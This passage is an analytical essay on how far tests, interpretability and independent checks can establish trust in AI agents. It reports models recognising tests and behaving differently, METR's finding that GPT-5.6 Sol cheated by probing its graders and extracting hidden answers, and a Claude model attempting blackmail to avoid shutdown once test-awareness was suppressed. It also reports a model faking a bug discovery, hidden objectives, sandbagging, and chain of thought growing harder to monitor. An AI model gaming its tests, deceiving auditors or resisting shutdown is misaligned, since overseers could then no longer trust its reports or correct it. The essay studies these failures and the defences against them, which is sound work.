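With enough attempts, a system can pass a test by luck. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a company tries 20 such versions, each on its own fresh set of trials, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The company could then release that version with a perfect record, although it is no better than the other 19. To check whether the pass was luck, the company would have to run new tests on the chosen version and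 accept the result.

### Work the tests never covered

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Watson for Oncology and the factory example show that this assumption can fail for any software, but it is especially likely to fail for language models because people can ask them for almost anything. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind that no test included. The agent could fail at all of them despite passing all 3,000 trials, which would bring the number of possible failures to about 110,000 a day.

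Users who want a model to misbehave look for requests that the testers missed, and they can share what they find. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a weakness in one copy exists in all of them.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the difficulty grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. A test that asks the coding agent for one isolated change may show little about how it behaves in a session where it works for hours and passes tasks to other agents.

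Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. The forty-line change belongs to many classes, such as changes by this agent, changes to login pages, and changes made from an ambiguous request. The agent's success rate may differ in each, and reliabilism alone does not determine which one matters. In practice, the developer should use the agent's record on the changes most like this one, even though that record will contain fewer trials and so give a weaker bound.

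### When a model recognises a test

Testers can address these problems by collecting more varied cases and drawing them from real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. A language model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, so even a large and varied set of tests may misrepresent how the model behaves elsewhere.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read what the model writes, including its chain of thought, and count how often it mentions that it may be in a test. Researchers can also show it a mixture of test and real conversations and ask which are which, though this measures whether the model can tell them apart when asked, not whether it does so unprompted. A third method is to look for signs of recognition in the model's activations.

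The methods can give very different answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model.) A breakdown by turn, meaning a single step in a conversation, shows how much of this reached the text:

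| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Reading the text alone revealed awareness of being tested in 1.1 per cent of turns, while the two methods together revealed it in 7.6 per cent. The internal method also missed cases, giving no clear sign in most of the turns where the model wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic still considered the overall rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

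Later system cards still report evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being evaluated and reasoned about how its outputs would be graded, though the effects on its behaviour appeared modest. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, showed what Anthropic called significant rates of awareness, which the model did not always put into words. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can show.

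A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Researchers can check by suppressing the activation patterns associated with recognition and seeing how behaviour changes. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic thought the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests, or that suspecting a test might be part of how it spots misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Mowshowitz adds that the intervention reduced what the model wrote about being in a test but had less effect on awareness it did not put into words. The experiment may therefore have understated how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

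The effect on the rule of three depends on how the model acts when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 29 per cent of trials, the cautious course is to discard those trials and keep the other 2,130. This raises the bound only from 10,000 to about 14,000 failures a day, if the remaining trials are still a fair sample and the researchers have found every trial in which the model suspected a test. It is doubtful that the sample is still fair, because the scenarios a model most easily recognises as tests may be the dramatic ones that testers wrote to find its worst behaviour.

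Testers get some protection from a model's imperfect ability to recognise tests. A model that misbehaved whenever it failed to recognise a test would have at least an even chance of passing 3,000 tests only if it missed no more than about one in 4,300. But a model could also misbehave only when it was confident that it was not being tested. If it wrongly reached that confidence in one test in 100,000, it would have a 97 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. If it also correctly reached that confidence in 1 per cent of real conversations, it could misbehave 100,000 times a day in a service handling 10 million conversations daily.

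Running more ordinary trials cannot show whether a model behaves well only when it thinks it might be in a test, because such a model would produce nearly the same record as one that always behaves well. To extend the result to real use, the company needs separate evidence that the model's behaviour does not depend on suspecting a test. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam says he thinks evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

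### Scoring a model that cheats

A model's score on a test of ability can depend on a judgement about its conduct, though evaluators normally think of the two as separate. One example is the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

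METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

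| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two fairly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. Discarding the six gives a rate of 50 per cent, based on only four tasks. In METR's data, discarding the cheating attempts left no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

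None of the three choices is neutral. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats skill at beating the test as skill at the task. METR also has to detect cheating before scoring it, and notes that a task's wording can influence how often a model cheats. The same doubt applies to the coding agent's 3,000 clean trials if the agent could read the tests that decided whether each change worked.

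Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots. METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

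### What evaluators claim for their results

Evaluators do not claim that passing their tests proves a model safe. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, but that they are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen thinks evaluations already provide fairly strong evidence that when current systems complete tasks in ways people did not want, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

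METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly overt, and that OpenAI detected incidents itself and shared them. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that are equally overt, but weaker for concealment, because catching clumsy attempts does not show how many skilful ones went unnoticed.

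METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI has since reported that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Either better behaviour or better concealment could explain this drop. METR says evaluators cannot rule out concealment with the usual pre-release tests because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

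## What looking inside a model shows

With deeper access, evaluators could examine the model itself as well as its behaviour. A company that suspects its coding agent of behaving well only during tests can record everything the agent's network computes. The argument that this would settle the question runs as follows:

1. A trustworthy model and a model that behaves well only when tested can produce the same test record.
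2. Whatever makes them act differently elsewhere lies in their computation.
3. Researchers can read enough of that computation to find the difference.
4. So researchers can tell the two models apart.

The first step holds for any fixed set of tests, but auditors can adapt their tests by talking to the model, putting it in odd situations and following up on anything strange. In one large comparison of auditing tools, this approach revealed more than examining the network's internals did.

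The difference does lie in the computation, since a model's parameters and input fix the probability of every word it writes. But researchers mostly read activations, which exist only while the network is processing a particular text. If an agent would plant a weakness only in a bank's software, the computation responsible may never happen while it is changing a florist's login page. The tendency is then still in the parameters, but nobody knows how to read it from them directly. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much of the computation researchers can read, and for which inputs.

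### Reading and changing activations

Suppose a researcher asks a model to think of a sport and then name it. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but imagine that this model's activation just before it answers has only three, (5, 1, 3). The first number stands for soccer, the second for rugby and the third for the instruction to answer in one word.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing in a model's activations. To build a probe for soccer, they collect activations from cases that involved soccer and cases that did not, then find weights that separate the two groups. In the toy model, the weights (1, 0, 0) would work and give this activation a soccer score of 5. Researchers can build a probe for deception in the same way if they have examples of deception to train it on.

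A probe detects only what its builders chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find the concepts without being told what they are. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and its z is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. It also penalises the sum of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. In the toy model, a perfect autoencoder would return 5 × soccer + 1 × rugby + 3 × one-word answer. The list of directions is long because networks seem to store more concepts than their activations have numbers, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders with 73,728 features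 trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activations contain 2,304 numbers. Someone must then work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

An intervention changes the activation and then runs the rest of the network. Swapping the first two numbers in (5, 1, 3) gives (1, 5, 3), and if those numbers control the answer, the model's answer should change to rugby. Interventions matter because a probe can detect information that the network contains but does not use.

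Gurnee and colleagues (2026) carried out this swap on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The model had been about to answer "Soccer". When they exchanged the strengths of its soccer and rugby directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, it answered "Rugby".

They found the directions with a new method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the network, they measured how a tiny change to an activation would alter the final layer, at that point in the text and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J. Multiplying an activation h by J estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own last step turns that into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

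word scores = W × norm(J × h)

W is the model's own table for turning final activations into words, and norm rescales the numbers. Sorting the scores gives a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

These directions make up a small part of what the network represents. When Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept in two, the part that the lens could read carried 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. A model may therefore be unable to report most of what it computes, and this lens may be unable to read it.

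### Explanations that survive scrambling the model

An explanation can be easy to read and still have little to do with the model. Researchers learned this from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018 people judged these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two better tests. One replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

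Some methods passed. Others, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network the researchers had scrambled. With a photograph of a junco, a small bird, several methods still showed the bird's outline after much of the network had become random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about birds or the network. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if an explanation of a diagnosis stays the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses to CT scans at random, it did not explain the diagnosis.

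Sparse autoencoders have since shown the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to untrained language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on some information about which words are in the text, so a feature can respond consistently to legal terms even if the network doesn't use the concept of law.

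Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features by building artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The best found 43 per cent of the true directions, while the other three found only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, just as 7 + 5 and 10 + 2 both make 12. Missing the rare features is especially serious for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous tendency.

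They also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of the autoencoders' components at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. This is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than it first appears, because in one version the directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves room to learn something. The editing result shows that interventions need controls too. A direction that only overlaps with the one the network uses can still change the output when a researcher intervenes on it, so a successful edit does not prove that the feature's label is right.

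This means that standard scores cannot validate a set of features, though some of the features may still be real. A particular finding is credible only if it predicts something that researchers can check separately.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. During training, a separate program, the reward model, often scores a language model's answers. The researchers trained a language model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to satisfy those biases while concealing that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The study compared black-box access, in which auditors can only give the model text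 and read its output, with white-box access, which lets them examine its internals. Three of the four teams found the objective.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to this model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings even when someone asked for banana bread or for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, so the lens had picked up a trace of the hidden objective on unrelated prompts. This partly answers the worry that a tendency stays invisible until something triggers it. But the researchers already knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge might easily have overlooked them in a list that also included "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

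Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran the experiment on a larger scale. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

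| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, conversation only | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Many varied answer openings, which the model must continue | 51.6% |
| Many varied pieces of raw text, which the model must continue | 58.0% |

The best tools did not read the network's internals. Tools that read or changed its activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models that had been through the stronger training against confessing. Trying to make the models more honest backfired because they often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those.

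Reading a model's activations can miss some behaviours. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and no tool that used the models' internals helped to find this. Several of those tools took their readings from 50 general questions that didn't need to involve an Anthropic researcher, so the behaviour may not have been active. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

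In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, asked a team of human auditors to examine five models and say which were sandbagging, or hiding abilities during tests. After 160 hours of work, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that were not. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right. Probes for deception correctly pointed to one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the team could not tell which readings to believe.

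### Why planted objectives are imperfect tests

A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. They recorded both models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web pages and subtracted the earlier model's from the later one's. The difference alone often revealed the topic. When a model had been trained on false facts about baking, for example, adding the difference to its activations made it answer unrelated requests with recipes. An AI agent given this information did more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models.

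Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the trace. A company's real training is similarly varied, so a tendency that emerged from it might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. They took the idea of training on documents from Marks and colleagues, who may therefore have succeeded partly because their model was easy to audit.

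In other respects, planted objectives are harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues let one team design its models to defeat the other team, and they note that tendencies arising by accident may be easier to catch. A company can also compare versions of its own model from different stages of training, and may notice when a behaviour begins. But auditors in these games know there is probably something to find. A company doesn't know whether its agent has a hidden objective, so it has to decide when to stop looking.

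### What the lens found in production models

The more persuasive results from 2026 concern models that nobody had trained to hide anything. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model never did so in 180 runs, but while it read the emails, before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat" as well as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the directions for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and pretence, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, about 7 per cent.

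By the rule of three, 180 clean runs would have put the upper bound at about 1.7 per cent. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that bound for situations the model takes to be real, but it does not provide a better one, because customers do not use the altered network and suppressing 28 directions may have disturbed more than the suspicion of being tested. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

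The lens also showed useful warning signs during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one session, after failing to find a bug in some code, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readings when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared as it wrote the word "add", before its text had mentioned any deception.

One of the paper's own experiments gives reason to be cautious about concluding from a reading like this that the model intended to deceive. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was asked to write an ordinary credit-card checker, the readings included "fraud", "secretly" and "trick". But many of the same words appeared in readings from an earlier version, which had read documents about cheating but had not yet been through the training in which it learned to cheat on a large share of tasks.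 The words might reflect a tendency to cheat or what the model had recently read about. To find out which, someone would have to see what each version did.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these readings is enough. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single item in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the part of the network that the lens reads, so an agent that had made a habit of cheating might do it without producing unusual readings.

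### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is far easier to read than activations, since it is already in words. A developer can read what the coding agent wrote before it chose a one-hour login session. The text explains that choice only if it is faithful, meaning that it states the considerations that actually produced the choice.

Researchers can measure the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning by changing something in the request, such as adding a hint that points to a particular answer. They then take the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and count how often the reasoning mentions it. If the hint changed 200 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 60 of them, the reasoning was faithful about that influence 30 per cent of the time. The figure would apply only to hints of that kind and would be weak evidence about influences that nobody thought to vary.

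Models can do some reasoning without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the copied text.

Models also write reasons that cannot have caused the choice they support. In another experiment, the researchers found questions on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. They then began its answer with the option it had rejected. In 88 per cent of cases the model argued for that option. The researchers had made the choice, so the model's argument could not explain it, but a reader who saw only the finished answer would have found the argument sensible. Meanwhile, the lens showed the word "BUT" in capitals, an objection that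 did not appear in the written answer.

The reasons in this experiment were given after the choice. Reasoning written beforehand can be more informative, because the model may need the written steps to reach its answer. It can also be useful when incomplete, since a monitor can detect misconduct without a full account of why the agent acted, as long as the text reveals the misconduct. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes it as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

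OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card calls the decrease "substantial". In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers had co-signed a paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

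OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. That improvement could be real even though Astra is harder to monitor. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought may now miss more misconduct, which weakens any evidence for the improvement that comes from such a monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

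Outside experts worry more about later models than about Astra. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which runs activations through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before each word. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) did not think this necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

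### When one AI system interprets another

A person cannot look through 73,728 features, so researchers increasingly use language models to label features, search transcripts and, in AuditBench, run the whole investigation. Some systems translate an activation directly into sentences. Sentences can express more than a list of single words, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they carry a greater risk of confabulation, meaning statements with no basis in the activation.

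The clearest gain is scale. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, but a fresh copy of the agent starts without knowing it. The researchers could therefore compare the tools fairly, and they found that some promising ones were useless or harmful.

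The agents were not especially good investigators. In two-thirds of the runs where they had the text-completion tool without the extra help that generated varied inputs, they never used it. In another case, the hidden behaviour was to fake solutions by writing the expected test answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder had flagged features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have followed it up.

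Using a second model to interpret the first also raises a new question of trust, since the interpreter is as opaque as the model it examines. If the second model reports that the features look harmless, the company has replaced one unexplained verdict with another, and the two models may share errors. Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals end with someone who has the evidence applies here too.

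The problem is much smaller when the interpreter suggests something people can test. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that the right hypothesis is hard to think of but easy to check. If the agent suggests that a model flatters Anthropic's researchers, anyone can send the model the same essay twice, once with a line saying that the author works at Anthropic, and compare the replies. The result does not depend on how the agent got the idea or whether it understood the features it was looking at. A report that the agent found nothing cannot be tested this way.

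### Whether anyone needs to understand the model

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The failures of saliency maps support her argument, because a model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation that might be false. No one knows how to build a coding agent that simple, but a company can still follow part of her advice by having the agent write a short, readable program that makes the decisions. For example, an opaque agent could draft the rules for locking a customer's account, and an engineer could check them line by line.

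Alex John London took the opposite position in the same year, arguing that in medicine accuracy can matter more than explanation. The aspirin precedent supports him, and his view seems right for a narrow system that reads scans, provided somebody keeps checking the results. It is less convincing for an agent that, unlike aspirin, can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers and doctors who use opaque autonomous systems should at first think of themselves as handlers, like people who work with dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but remains responsible for what the team does. Wood also separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its morals. A targeting system that always hits its target may deserve less trust than one that sometimes holds back because civilians are near.

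The analogy fits how people come to depend on a tool they have used for years. It fits less well when a company replaces the model behind the tool overnight, which is like giving the handler a different dog with the same name. Wood accepts that the comparison has limits and treats it as a starting point.

People who want to see inside models differ in what they expect to learn. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called interpretability urgent in 2025, while the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda warned that year against expecting it to detect deception reliably. These positions are compatible because a method can be urgently worth pursuing and still be unfit to certify a model. Most of the evidence since then supports Nanda's warning, though the Jacobian lens has made Amodei's hopes look more reasonable than they did after the results with sparse autoencoders.

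The more often an audit finds problems that exist, the more a clean result should reassure a company. Suppose a company thinks it 10 per cent likely that its agent has a hidden tendency. Assume also, generously, that audits never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds such tendencies 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5 per cent. If it finds them 22 per cent of the time, the average across tools for the hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to about 8 per cent. That audit may still be worth its cost, but so small a drop gives the company little reason to release an agent it would otherwise have held back.

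## What makes a check independent

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon makes his name by proving theorems in the ordinary way, then begins to announce results with a note that the proof is too long to print but that he has verified it himself. Other Martians can reconstruct some of these proofs but not others. Simon's prestige is so great that they accept all his results anyway, under the heading "Simon says".

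Tymoczko was writing about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) traces the problem to the 1850s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that any smallest map needing a fifth colour must contain one of 1,936 arrangements of regions, and their computer program ruled these out one by one. No person could follow the whole calculation. According to the website experimentalmath.info, some critics objected that the proof amounted to "the computer says", and others asked how accepting it differed from believing a theorem because the mathematician John von Neumann said so.

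Tymoczko thought the computer was an authority just as Simon was. If mathematicians accept one and not the other, the only possible reason is that they have strong evidence that computers are reliable and none that Simon is. This slightly understates the Martians' evidence, since they had reconstructed some of Simon's proofs. But those proofs were probably the easier ones, so the evidence was weakest for the harder results, where the Martians most needed it.

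The Martians could have asked Simon for something anyone could check without having to trust him. They could have given the problem to another mathematician who was unlikely to make the same mistakes. They could also have made sure whoever vouched for the result had nothing to gain from Simon's success. A company with a coding agent has the same options.

### Answers that carry their own proof

Suppose a school has to divide its pupils between two buses so that no two pupils who have quarrelled travel together. Mathematicians would draw a graph, with a dot for each pupil and a line for each quarrel, and ask whether two colours are enough to give the ends of every line different colours. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the school has to take its word. A *certifying* program also returns evidence for its answer. It works like this:

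1. Put any pupil on bus A.
2. Put everyone that pupil has quarrelled with on bus B, put everyone those pupils have quarrelled with on bus A, and so on. For each pupil, record whose quarrel led to the placement.
3. If two pupils who have quarrelled end up on the same bus, trace both back through the records until the two trails meet. Together with the quarrel between them, the trails form a ring with an odd number of pupils. Return this ring as proof that the answer is no.
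4. If some pupils still have no place, start again with one of them. Once everyone has a place, return the two lists as proof that the answer is yes.

The school checks a yes by confirming that the two pupils in each quarrel are on different buses. It checks a no by confirming that each pupil in the ring has quarrelled with the next. The buses would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible when the number of pupils is odd. If Ana has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cai and Cai with Ana, and there are only two buses, two of them must share a bus.

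The school does not have to trust the program or the person who wrote it, because a correct list is correct even if a saboteur wrote the program. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues describe programs of this kind for many other problems. Mehlhorn had learned why they matter when an early program in his own software library, LEDA, gave wrong answers about whether some graphs could be drawn without crossing lines.

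Proof assistants apply the same idea to mathematics. In Lean, for example, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. The rest of the software can help find a proof, but only the kernel can accept one. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is only about 400 lines long, which is short enough for many people to read. A language model can guess wildly at a proof because the kernel, if it works, will reject a wrong one.

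Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant called Coq to check the four-colour theorem in 2005. Twelve referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it. Hales then led a project that completed a formal, computer-checked proof in 2014. Mathematicians still rely on a computer for both theorems, but they can rerun the proofs on other machines and check them with kernels that other people wrote.

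OpenAI faced the problem of "Simon says" on a larger scale in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* describe the collection. Many manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that results without them could contain errors.

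If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can accept that the formal theorem follows from Lean's rules without knowing anything about the model. The other manuscripts are still better than Simon's notes because they contain arguments a mathematician can read. But somebody has to read them, and if one referee needed two weeks for each, the whole collection would take about 28 years.

A formal proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An engineer who represented bank balances this way could prove that no customer is ever overdrawn, whatever the software did. A theorem can also assume conditions that can never all be true, and then the proof is valid but the theorem applies to no actual case. So for each formalised manuscript, a mathematician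 still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

Software has the same difficulty. A coding agent could supply a proof that no login session lasts longer than the permitted time. If the agent misread the request and set that time to a month, the proof checker would still accept the proof, and customers could stay logged in for a month. The proof shows that the code meets its specification, but someone still has to compare the specification with what the company wanted.

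Within these limits, the method is very effective. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test compilers, the software that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and reported more than 325 new bugs. They also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have been formally proved correct, and found errors in the unproved parts but none in the proved ones.

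Most questions have no such certificate, including some that look much like the one about the buses. If the school had three buses, a correct list would still prove that a division was possible. But nobody knows how to give a short, easily checked proof of impossibility in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is a way. The questions a company asks about an AI agent are usually even less suited to certificates. No certificate can prove that customers will find the new login page easier to use, or that the agent will behave well next year, so the company has to rely on somebody's judgement.

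### A second source

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a program can be dangerous even if its source code contains nothing wrong. His example happens to be a login program. He altered a compiler in three steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in.
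2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it put both changes into the copy.
3. He compiled this version, then restored the original source code.

From then on, anyone who read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find nothing suspicious, but the working compiler would still add the secret password, and so would every compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write themselves, however closely they inspect it.

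David A. Wheeler developed a method called diverse double-compiling to detect this attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, which produces a new compiler that should do what the source code says. The tester then uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again and compares the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler. The two should match if compilation always gives the same output from the same input and the suspect was built from that source. They will differ if the suspect contains Thompson's trick, unless the second compiler contains it too. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted compiler.

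The second compiler can be slower than the first and produce clumsier code, since it is used only for this check. It is useful because whoever sabotaged the first compiler probably did not sabotage the second in the same way. Even a perfect match shows only that the working compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code for faults.

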